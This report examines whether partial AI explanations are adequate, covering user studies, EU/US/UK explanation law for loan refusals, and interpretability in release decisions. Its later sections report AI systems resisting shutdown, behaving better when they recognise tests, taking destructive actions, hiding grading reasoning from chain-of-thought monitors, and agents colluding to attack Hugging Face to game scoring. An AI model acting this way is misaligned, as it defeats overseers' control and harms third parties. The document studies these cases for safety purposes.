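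Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people also draw wrong conclusions about one decision from an explanation of the whole model. They gave 200 people four kinds of explanation for a medical risk prediction and asked them to mark statements as true, false or impossible to infer. One explanation showed which facts mattered most to the model overall. Participants inferred from it whether a particular fact raised or lowered one patient's risk, which it didn't show.

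Participants correctly judged 85% of the statements about what a map of the model's decisions showed, 68% for feature importance, 53% for counterfactuals and 50% for a description of the model's structure. They did much worse at recognising what the explanations left out. Their best score was 39%, for counterfactuals, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. People who understood more of what the explanations showed were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

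Xuan, Small and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the most misleading. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The study tested only four kinds of explanation, and in the main statistical analysis only counterfactuals differed significantly from the description of the model's structure in how well people recognised the explanation's limits. A more worrying finding is that, for feature importance and the description of the model's structure, people who wrongly thought they could infer the answer were more confident than people who realised they couldn't. Asking readers how sure they are would therefore be a poor way to find out who has misread an explanation.

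### Do explanations improve decisions?

A reader might misunderstand an explanation and still make better decisions with it. To test whether an explanation improves decisions, researchers have to compare people who have the AI system's output and an explanation with people who have only the output. Comparing them with people who have no AI system also includes the effect of the output itself. Suppose loan officers make the right decision 70% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with a model's recommendation, whether or not it comes with an explanation. Officers who get a recommendation and an explanation then do ten percentage points better than officers working alone, but none of that improvement is due to the explanation.

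In *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, a meta-analysis of earlier experiments, Haag (2025) found that AI support with explanations improved people's performance, but the explanations had no detectable effect compared with AI predictions alone. A larger meta-analysis by Haag (2026), with 4,589 participants, compared explained AI support with unaided decisions. The type of explanation made no significant difference by itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the average gain in the published literature may be too high.

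These averages include many tasks, and explanations may help with some of them. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2025) reviewed studies of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. Benefits were less common when the task was about the image than when it was about the AI system. This makes sense because a saliency map is direct evidence about the model but only indirect evidence about, say, whether a patient has a tumour. The AI system's accuracy strongly affected the results, while the features of the explanations had surprisingly little effect.

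An explanation that helps people change a model's output may not help them predict it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 people read reviews, guessed how a model would classify them, and edited the text to make the model less confident. None of the explanations improved the guesses, but some global explanations helped people make more effective edits. Each group had only about 25 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement in the guesses.

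Small groups are a wider problem in this research. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that 194 papers, or 88.2% of the user studies it reviewed, gave no justification for their sample size. It also criticised papers for generalising from their participants to "people" or "users" in general. Xuan and colleagues did calculate in advance that they needed about 318 participants to have a good chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they had 316.

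### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) divides tests of explanations into three levels. The most direct, called application-grounded, uses real tasks and the people who normally do them. For example, doctors might diagnose patients with and without the explanations. A lender could check whether refused applicants who receive a particular explanation letter are more likely to succeed when they reapply. Such tests give the best evidence that an explanation is adequate for a purpose, but they are slow and expensive. Their results also apply only to that purpose, so a letter that helps people reapply may be useless for detecting discrimination.

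Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks, often with members of the public. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output, or say what would have to change to produce a different output. The experiments with Alex and the loan table are tests of this kind. They can show what people understand, but the results may depend on how much effort participants make. Chromik's supervised participants explored the explanations for 9.8 minutes, while the online participants spent 3.8 minutes and made larger prediction errors. Someone whose own mortgage is at stake might spend longer than either group.

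Researchers can also combine the two levels. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) followed a test in a real car with an online experiment. The researchers showed 120 people videos of three events from the drive and asked how much they agreed with the driver's first, mistaken idea of why the car acted as it did. They deliberately didn't ask about the correct idea, because the explanation practically stated it and people might just have agreed. This was sensible, since such a question would test only whether people had read the explanation.

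The third level, functionally grounded evaluation, involves no people. It uses a formal measure, such as the number of facts in a sufficient reason or the faithfulness score of a circuit, as a proxy for the explanation's quality. Such measures are inexpensive and can detect false explanations, which participants usually can't. But Doshi-Velez and Kim think these measures are most appropriate after experiments with people have shown that they correspond to something people need. Xuan, Small and colleagues used models simple enough for the explanations to be completely faithful, and participants still misread them, so a perfect faithfulness score can't show that an explanation is adequate for its reader.

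### What a restricted explanation should pass

A lender can test a type of letter on a sample of people before sending it out. Part of the test should ask readers to predict the system's output for cases within the letter's scope. For example, someone who has read A's explanation should be able to say what would happen if A applied again with a guarantor and nothing else changed. Another group should answer the same questions without the letter, because some answers will be easy to guess.

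Readers who have to check the system's decisions should also be able to spot a wrong one. The test should include known mistakes, and the researchers should count separately how often people accept correct outputs and how often they reject incorrect ones. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 loan applications. An officer who accepts every recommendation makes 80 correct decisions without catching any errors. Another officer who rejects 15 of the 20 wrong recommendations and 15 of the right ones also makes 80 correct decisions, but catches 15 errors.

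This is a fair demand of an explanation for a loan officer, who knows the lender's policy and can check the decision against it. It is less fair for A, who may have no independent way to tell whether a refusal was correct. But if A's letter is meant to help people decide whether to appeal, it should tell them enough about the policy to check the decision against it.

Finally, readers should be able to say what the explanation doesn't cover. For A's letter, the questions could include whether the guarantor mattered more than the income, and whether a guarantor would help someone with a past default. The correct answer to both is "cannot tell from the letter". These questions need to be scored separately from the answerable ones, because in the test by Xuan and colleagues, someone who chose "cannot tell" every time would have got 60% of the answers right without understanding anything.

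If many readers fail this part, the lender should change the letter. The lender could find out what people most often misread and address that directly: "A guarantor would have been enough in your case. This doesn't mean it was the most important factor, or that it would be enough for someone else. The effect of each factor on your application is listed below." A general warning that the explanation is incomplete probably won't help much, because it doesn't tell readers which of their conclusions is wrong.

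## What do courts and regulators accept as enough?

The law in many countries sets a minimum for what a lender must tell a refused applicant, so the lender can't word A's letter entirely as it likes. To set these standards of adequacy, judges and legislators have had to decide which omissions to accept, usually without knowing much about how the system works.

### A refused phone contract

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a decision about them solely by automated means and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) interpreted this phrase in February 2025.

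In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain. The agency replied that trade secrecy protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

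The agency had told CK her score and added that it had given certain socio-demographic facts about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had arrived at the score. The information the agency gave her also showed that she had very good credit standing, while according to the assessment the operator relied on, she couldn't pay €10 a month. The agency may therefore have explained a different assessment from the one that lost her the contract.

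The city of Vienna nevertheless refused to enforce the ruling, so CK went to the city's administrative court, which appointed an expert. The expert thought CK needed at least her own data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the agency should provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

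The CJEU held, without adopting this list, that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough.

The court based this on the purpose of the right. People can contest an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR, but they can't do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. The court also compared translations of the regulation. The English version uses "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese use words for "useful", the Romanian uses "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish terms convey importance. The court treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation has to satisfy all of them.

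The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful. A company may simplify, but it has to describe the process that produced the result. If the agency made two different assessments of CK, it must explain how it reached the one used in the decision. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

For credit scoring, the court suggested that it might be enough to give people a counterfactual explanation, which tells them to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The court said only that the Vienna court "could" find such an explanation transparent and intelligible enough, and it didn't specify how many changes a company has to mention.

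Suppose A's lender is in the EU and its software refuses A without human involvement. The shortest notice that would plausibly comply is something like this:

> Our system refused your application automatically. It used your repayment record, your income, your job and whether you have a guarantor. It would have approved your application if you had a high income or a guarantor and everything else was the same.

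The notice leaves out that A's clean record was essential and that the stable job is what makes a guarantor worth having. A lender might also try to shorten it by deleting "or a guarantor". The judgment refers to variation in "the personal data taken into account", which suggests that the lender should cover every fact it used, but the lender could argue that one informative change is enough. The judgment doesn't settle this, although the choice of counterfactual can decide what the applicant finds out, as with the bank that mentioned only income.

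A's lender could more simply state its whole rule: "We lend to people with no past default who have either a high income or both a stable job and a guarantor." The court objected to complexity, so a complete explanation that fits in one sentence should be acceptable.

### Who sees the trade secrets

Austrian law used to deny people access to their data, as a rule, whenever access would reveal a company's trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see, but it can't refuse all information.

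A may therefore get a short explanation of the decision and the authority a fuller one. Unlike A, an authority that has the rule can check whether the short explanation is true.

But the company starts this procedure by claiming that it has something to protect. If the lender sends A a neat but false summary and never mentions trade secrets, nobody compares the summary with the model until A becomes suspicious and complains. The Vienna court had warned that the right would be useless if companies could give incorrect information. The GDPR lets authorities demand any information they need for an investigation, so a complaint can lead to a real check.

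### When a person makes the final decision

Many lenders use a model's output without letting it decide alone, and the GDPR right covers some of these cases. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes an earlier CJEU ruling from 2023 about the German credit agency SCHUFA. Under that ruling, calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to contract with someone. This still leaves out cases in which a loan officer treats the score as one factor among several.

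Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, can cover those. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the online text of the provision, the right to an explanation belongs to anyone affected by a decision that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

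Article 86 lets the person ask the organisation using the AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". It doesn't define "main elements".

The Article 86 right has three exceptions. One covers systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, which Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. Other EU or national laws can also restrict the right, and it doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC reads this last exception to mean that Article 86 doesn't apply whenever the GDPR's right to an explanation does. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption therefore questioned how much the new right adds, but argued that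 it could still be useful.

If a loan officer refused A after consulting the model, a minimal notice might read:

> Our credit model recommended refusal, and a loan officer agreed after reading your file. The main elements of the decision were your low income and the lack of a guarantor.

A learns from this that a model was involved and that a person had the final say. The explanation doesn't cover whether either change would have been enough, or whether the officer would have refused without the recommendation, which even the officer may not know.

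BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues for a more demanding reading. Both laws use the word "meaningful", and both rights exist so that people can exercise other rights, so BEUC would apply the CJEU's reasoning to Article 86. On this reading, the explanation should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act itself, such as a lack of effective human oversight. The minimal notice above would fail, because "a loan officer agreed" could describe a careful review or a single click. BEUC's argument about purpose is persuasive, but the phrase "main elements" is limited support for such a demanding duty, and BEUC itself wants official guidelines to settle what the article requires.

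### From what date?

In July 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems but left the wording of Article 86 unchanged. Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives the amended timetable, under which the Act applies from 2 August 2026 except for listed parts, and Article 86 isn't one of them. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the same date for all remaining provisions that the Omnibus didn't postpone. On this reading, the Article 86 right to an explanation already applies.

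However, Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying the systems in Annex III don't apply until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. One could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

The amended Article 111(2), in the official text on EUR-Lex, makes this argument less important in practice. If a high-risk system was on the market or in use before the high-risk rules start to apply, the Act applies to the companies that supply or use it only if its design changes significantly from that date. Read literally, this means a private lender using a credit model today owes A no explanation under Article 86 before December 2027, and may never owe one if it leaves the model as it is. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply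 by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes. None of these provisions mentions Article 86 by name, so a court could still take another view. In the meantime, A can rely on the GDPR.

### Principal reasons in the United States

American lenders have a narrower duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require them to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal, or tell them they can ask for those reasons. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule that it isn't enough to cite the lender's internal standards or say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

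The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also lets lenders name a factor without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, so they can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

The commentary is much stricter about accuracy. The reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The lender must disclose such a factor even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with creditworthiness; the commentary's example is "age of automobile". In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the reasons must be faithful even when they aren't plausible.

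Lenders that use a scoring system also need a way to identify the principal reasons. One method in the commentary is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. The lender averages those people's scores on each factor and picks the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average.

We can try this with the points version of the lender's rule (three for a clean record, two for a high income, one each for a stable job and a guarantor, and five to pass). Two kinds of applicant score exactly five: those with a clean record and a high income but nothing else, and those with a clean record, a stable job and a guarantor but a low income. If they are equally common, the calculation looks like this:

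| Factor | Average points of those who just pass | A's shortfall | B's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean record | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| High income | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Stable job | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Guarantor | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A's principal reasons are therefore income and the missing guarantor. Apart from the standard legal wording that goes with every refusal, the notice could be as short as this:

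> Reasons for refusal: income; guarantor.

It doesn't say how much income would have been enough, or that A needed only one of the two.

The method works well for B because the past default has by far the largest shortfall, so the lender has to mention it. A separate paragraph of the commentary also requires this, since lenders must disclose any factor that causes an automatic refusal. "Low income and no guarantor" was a sufficient reason for B's refusal, but a lender that gave only that reason would break the US rule.

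The method can also list a factor that made no difference. An applicant with a past default, a high income, a stable job and no guarantor might fall short by three points on the default and half a point on the guarantor. A notice listing both would report the shortfalls accurately, but it would wrongly suggest that finding a guarantor might help.

A neural network doesn't assign points to each factor, so a lender that uses one must rank the factors another way. The commentary allows any method that produces results substantially similar to those of the methods it describes. Shapley values would give the same leading reasons for A and B, but the commentary doesn't say whether their results would be similar enough in general.

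The CFPB addressed such questions in two circulars, the first of which, Circular 2022-03, concerned credit decisions based on complex algorithms. In Circular 2023-03, it said that lenders using AI couldn't rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons didn't specifically and accurately identify why they had refused someone. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), along with 65 other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawals are not necessarily final.

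Withdrawing the circulars didn't change Regulation B or the commentary. If a lender's model refused B because of the default, the lender is still giving an inaccurate reason when it ticks "insufficient income" on a form. But lenders no longer have the guidance that explicitly applied this principle to AI.

### Six types of explanation in the UK

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took a broader approach in guidance it published with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. The guidance distinguishes six types of explanation:

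- **Rationale:** the reasons for the decision.
- **Responsibility:** who developed and runs the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- **Data:** what data went into the decision and how.
- **Fairness:** what the organisation did to avoid bias.
- **Safety and performance:** how accurate and reliable the system is.
- **Impact:** how the organisation considered the system's effects on people and society.

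This guidance is not a statutory code, so it has less force than the other standards here. The ICO put it under review after the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's rules on automated decisions.

A short letter to A could cover the first two types: "We refused you because you have a low income and no guarantor. To ask for a person to review this, write to our credit manager." But A couldn't tell from this letter whether the lender tested its system for bias. The ICO's fairness type is useful because it covers how applicants in general are treated, which a letter about one refusal can't show.

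### What each notice is good for

The CJEU designed its standard for people who want to contest a decision. A notice that meets this standard gives A grounds for an objection, such as "You say a guarantor would have been enough, and my uncle had already agreed to be one." The notice under Article 86 also shows A whom to challenge, and whether to question the model's recommendation or the officer's judgement. The American notice identifies the disputed facts but gives A no rule to test them against.

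A list of factors can be better than a counterfactual for correcting mistakes. Suppose the lender has wrongly recorded A's job as unstable. On that file, the only single change that would lead to approval is a high income, so the lender could truthfully write, "With a high income, we would have approved you." A would have no reason to suspect an error. Under the American method, A would now fall half a point short on the job as well as the guarantor, and the notice might read "income; employment; guarantor". A knows that the job is stable and would probably ask about the second item. The GDPR gives people a separate right to access their data and check it, which A would need to use as well as asking for an explanation.

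Someone who wants to improve their chances needs to know what to change and by how much. The American notice is weakest at providing this information. Suppose the lender counts any income above €30,000 as high. Giving "income" as the reason would be equally correct for an applicant who earns €29,000 and one who earns €12,000, although the first might need only a small pay rise. The CJEU's phrase about the extent to which different data would have changed the result comes closer to requiring a figure, but doesn't clearly require one.

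### Can a compliant notice be useless?

The explanation "Income; guarantor" plausibly complies with the US rule, but A could read it without learning what to do next. BEUC fears that, without guidelines, the right in Article 86 will become "a purely formal obligation". Enforcing these rights can also take years. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and she was still trying to get her explanation when the CJEU gave its judgment more than five years later.

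Disclosing the whole model would serve A better than a short notice if the lender's rule fits in one sentence. If the model is a large neural network, it plainly would not, as defenders of short notices can point out. Even the formula that the Vienna expert requested might have meant little to CK.

The reply also depends on A being the only possible reader. An expert, an authority or a court can use a formula to test whether the short explanation is faithful, so the CJEU's procedure for trade secrets matters even to people who never see the secret.

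The weights are useless to the applicant, but that does not justify giving the shortest notice the law allows. "An income above €30,000 or a guarantor would have been enough" is only a few words longer than "income; guarantor". The lender may object that the figure reveals part of its scoring method to competitors. In the EU, it would have to submit that objection to an authority or a court, which would decide the matter.

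## Is a partial explanation enough to judge whether a system is safe to deploy?

A lender's refusal notice explains one decision that has already been made. A developer who is about to release a model has to judge millions of decisions the model hasn't made yet, on inputs nobody has seen. An explanation of part of the model can help, but how much depends on what the developer wants to conclude from it.

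### Cause, presence and absence

An explanation can support a claim that certain facts or components caused a particular output, that the model contains a certain process, or that the model contains no process of a certain harmful kind.

Suppose the lender replaces its rule with a neural network that reads 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, including the applicant's sex. An engineer adds a guarantor to A's file, and the network now approves the loan. Two runs on one file are enough to show that the missing guarantor caused the refusal. The engineer then finds a group of neurons that become active when an applicant has both a stable job and a guarantor. When the engineer switches these neurons off, the network refuses such applicants whom it had approved. The network therefore contains a process that combines the two facts, and the engineer can establish this without knowing what the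 other neurons do. But this doesn't show how widely the network relies on that process, because an explanation that works on one kind of prompt or file may fail on the next.

Neither finding shows that the network treats men and women alike. In training, it may have learned a rule that refuses women whose files show a particular combination of nine other facts. If all combinations are equally common, this rule affects one applicant in 1,024, and a random sample of 1,000 files has about a 38% chance of including none of these women. The engineer could therefore collect 1,000 true explanations without learning about the rule.

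To show that a harmful process is absent, an explanation must cover every component that could carry it out and every condition that could trigger it. This is occasionally easy. If the lender's software never passes the applicant's sex to the network, the network can't read it, though it might still infer sex from other facts. For a very small network, a verifier can check a whole region of inputs. Neither approach helps much with a language model that accepts any text, and the theorem against short, complete explanations gives little hope that someone could read an account of the whole system instead.

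A partial explanation isn't enough to show that a system is safe to deploy, because safety mostly depends on there being no harmful process anywhere in the system. Finding one harmless process doesn't establish that, though finding a harmful one can be a good reason to stop a release.

### Google DeepMind's change of course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer them completely. It now judges most of its work by proxy tasks, which are concrete tests on current models, chosen so that success would be evidence of progress towards a safety goal.

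After years of work, complete reverse-engineering still looked a long way off, and the useful results had come from very incomplete understanding. The team has the impression that networks have some readable structure that explains the main features of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Researchers have made little progress in understanding the tail. The team also thinks that very capable AI systems may arrive fairly soon, which makes it risky to rely on research that takes a long time to become useful.

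The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into labelled features, supported the same conclusion. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged progress by how accurately they reproduced the model's activity and how few active features they needed. The scores improved, and a perfect reproduction would be extremely useful, but it was unclear what researchers gained from slightly reducing a large error.

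The team learned more from practical tests. It had predicted that a classifier built on a few of these features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were better for finding things nobody had thought to look for. The team concluded that they were useful, but not enough to justify so much of the field's effort.

The team also recommends trying simple methods first. In one of its investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer and was warned in its instructions that the computer would shut down before it had finished them all. The model could disable the shutdown script, and it sometimes did so even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown, which could easily be mistaken for self-preservation.

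The researchers read Gemini's chain of thought and found a more mundane explanation. The model couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown, and it sometimes gave priority to the problems. To test this, they added a statement that the shutdown took precedence over everything else. Gemini then allowed the shutdown every time.

This is good evidence about the cause, because the behaviour disappeared when the researchers changed the supposed cause. It doesn't show that Gemini would accept being shut down in every situation. The explanation also doesn't fit every model. Palisade, a group that studies shutdown resistance, found that some of OpenAI's Codex models, which specialise in programming, still occasionally resisted after the same clarification. Google DeepMind's team could only guess why, because it had no access to the inside of those models.

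### The case for seeking full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal that Google DeepMind's team gave up. It argues, among other things, that different processes can produce the same behaviour, so a trustworthy model and one that behaves well only until supervision ends could respond identically to every test. The essay compares outside testing to looking for a bug in a program by printing a few values at a time. A programmer who switches to a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, may discover several wrong assumptions at once.

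The other main argument is that developers can't tell when a safety method will stop working on future models unless they know why it works. Knowing why gives them a better idea of which changes to a model would break it.

The essay also argues that progress towards full understanding can be measured. In 2022, researchers published a circuit for naming the recipient of a gift. It had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's newer circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, and a person can often fully understand such a circuit in a day. They also pass a somewhat harder test, which sets each component outside the circuit to its average value over all the training text instead of over prompts for the task.

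These are real improvements, but OpenAI found the circuits in models that it had trained from scratch for easier interpretation. The essay acknowledges that the method can't itself scale to the leading models, and expresses hope for a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, a language model from 2018. Every existing method still scores zero on the strongest tests that researchers can think of. The essay treats these scores as a sign that there is plenty of progress left to measure, but they also show that the field is far from an explanation that could support a release.

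A commenter on the essay questions whether full understanding is a coherent goal. If it means that one person can answer any question about the model, nobody could hold that much detail in mind. The person could instead look up the relevant details for each question. But to be certain of an answer, they would have to show that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which again requires knowledge of the whole model.

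One could settle for well-supported answers. The commenter used to be more optimistic about this but finds it difficult in practice, partly because other components may take over when researchers switch one off. The commenter also no longer sees how the ambitious programme differs from the practical one if well-supported answers are the aim.

Another reader, a mathematician, asked whether small regions, each with its own explanation, could together cover all the relevant data even if no single explanation did. Together, these explanations could support a claim about absence if someone proved that they left no important gaps. But the borders between regions would probably be hard to find, given that the circuit that worked for the first seven boxes in a list failed at the eighth.

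The same discussion includes a better argument for seeking a fuller explanation. Suppose a developer builds a lie detector from a model's internal activity and then trains the model until the detector stops going off. The training might remove the lying, or it might produce lies that the detector misses. Any method that gives developers a signal to optimise against has this problem. Researchers who understood how the lying arose might be able to correct the cause, though nobody has yet shown this on a leading model.

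### Do proxy tasks reward understanding?

Critics of the practical approach distinguish between learning something true about a model and improving a measure of its behaviour, such as how often it deceives people. A method can do either without the other. If a team continues only the projects that improve the measure, it will gradually select methods that change behaviour, whether or not anyone understands why they work. Research on a model's internals is also at a disadvantage because it takes more effort than prompting and has to produce better results.

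One recent method uses a language model to describe another model's internal activity in words. Its developers warn that nobody can tell which part of the activity led to a given description, and that the describing model may report structure that isn't there. A safety monitor built on such descriptions could do well on a benchmark and still report that a model suspected it was being tested when it didn't.

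Google DeepMind's team replies that a proxy task can test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and a second group tried to work out what it was. The second group couldn't succeed by changing the model's behaviour. A simple prediction, such as "removing this sentence from the prompt will make the model comply", can also serve as a proxy task.

That is a good answer for tasks of this kind, but it doesn't help with a task like "reduce the rate of deception", where a method can succeed for reasons nobody knows. The team itself gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such admissions but miss more strategic lies.

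Tests of understanding can be too easy as well. In the hidden-goal exercise, the investigators received a dataset that included the documents used to teach the goal, so some of them could find it with a sophisticated text search. In a real safety review, nobody knows whether there is a hidden goal, and a search might find nothing only because the method is weak.

The team thinks some researchers should keep doing ambitious work out of curiosity, with no practical aim, and accepts that the most important discoveries may come from it. But it thinks this work already attracts more people than its value justifies, though it admits that this is hard to judge.

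### Can explanations of parts show how the whole works?

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook criticise most XAI research as "divide-and-conquer", because it looks for the right method for each person and situation, such as LIME for someone comparing two classifiers or a counterfactual explanation for a refused applicant. Even if each explanation does its job, collecting more of them doesn't show how the system's parts work together. They argue that predicting how a system will behave in new situations requires understanding this, and that safety depends on these predictions.

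Their main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text from the internet. Researchers could make it classify an apple as a phone by attaching a paper label that said "phone". According to Kästner and Crook, ordinary reliability tests would not have predicted this. A method that highlights important parts of an image could point to the label, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the word instead of the fruit. Researchers found the explanation in neurons inside the model that respond to both images and text. Anyone who knows about those neurons can predict that other written labels will cause similar mistakes. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine an airport weapons scanner with the same weakness.

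They want researchers to study AI systems as biologists study organisms, by dividing a behaviour into simpler functions, finding the parts responsible for each and testing how the parts interact. Their example of this approach is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, which contains a circuit of about 50,000 parameters that detects curves. The researchers worked out that the circuit's early neurons respond to simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and still later ones combine lines into curves. One of the researchers then built an artificial version with the same design, setting its weights by hand. It responded to test images much as the original did, which is strong evidence that the researchers had understood the circuit.

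The best reply to Kästner and Crook is that the successes they cite are themselves partial explanations. The neurons that respond to words and pictures are a small part of CLIP, and the curve circuit performs one function in the early layers of one model. These explanations are more useful than a highlighted image because each describes a mechanism that operates on many inputs. A developer could therefore agree that explanations of single decisions don't add up to an understanding of the system, and still study one mechanism at a time.

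Kästner and Crook concede that researchers don't need to explain a model down to its parameters, and that relatively abstract descriptions will often be enough. They also regard the two approaches as complementary, and accept that studying a system's overall organisation may be worth the effort only when the stakes are high.

The reply doesn't remove their worry about safety, though. Finding the neurons behind one weakness in CLIP doesn't rule out others, and an airport would need some assurance about those too. The airport could get some of that assurance without explaining the model, by adding a second scanner of a different design and having staff search a random sample of the bags that the model had cleared. Unknown faults would then be less likely to cause harm, even if nobody could explain them.

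### Partial explanations in release decisions

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 show how a narrow explanation can change a safety judgement before a release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, so the result might only have shown that it behaved well when it knew it was being tested.

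Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic checked this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a direction in a model's internal activity. Adding or subtracting the vector strengthens or weakens whatever the direction represents. The team found a direction associated with recognising tests, subtracted it while the model was running and repeated the tests. The model now misbehaved in about 8% of cases.

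This explanation covers one process and its effect on one set of tests. It was enough to show that the 0% was not evidence of absence, which the team established by intervening in the model as well as observing it. The result also influenced Google DeepMind's team, which noted that sparse autoencoders had not outperformed the simpler steering method despite years of work on them.

The 8% is harder to interpret. The direction might include something related to misbehaviour as well as test recognition, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour. Google DeepMind's team doesn't think this happened here, but thinks researchers have to check for it. The method also only partly solved the problem, so the model may still have recognised some of the tests. Since the tests were contrived, 8% isn't an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

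Developers have since begun to report their use of such methods in system cards, the documents that describe their tests of a new model. In its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes using attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (which answer questions about a model's internal activity) to investigate particular behaviours as part of its alignment assessment.

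Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is "aware that these actions are transgressive". This matters for safety because the remedy would be different if the model had failed to recognise that an action was forbidden. But "aware" is an interpretation of the model's internal activity. Activity that distinguishes forbidden actions from permitted ones would support that interpretation without showing what part, if any, the activity plays in the model's choice.

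The same card reports that Mythos 5 often recognises tests or reasons about how it will be graded, and doesn't always write this down. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of Anthropic's card for another model, argues that people who monitor the chain of thought miss such reasoning. It also argues that Anthropic underestimated how often the model recognised tests, and that the AI systems grading the model came largely from the same family, so they may have shared its blind spots. The critique concludes that some of the card's verdicts are more confident than the methods justify, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. All three objections concern ways harmful behaviour could go unnoticed, so they most weaken claims that such behaviour is absent.

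### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

Incident investigators, by contrast, start with a known harm and look for its cause. In July 2026, AI agents (models that act through software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to explain why in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It investigated at OpenAI over six days, with a researcher from Redwood Research.

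Many of the agents had tasks that couldn't be solved in the permitted way, which the test's creators estimate is true of 30–40% of the target programs. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 of them joined the attack. By then they knew how to produce the correct answers by cheating, but their reasoning shows that they expected a scoring program to read the record of their actions and disqualify them. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers.

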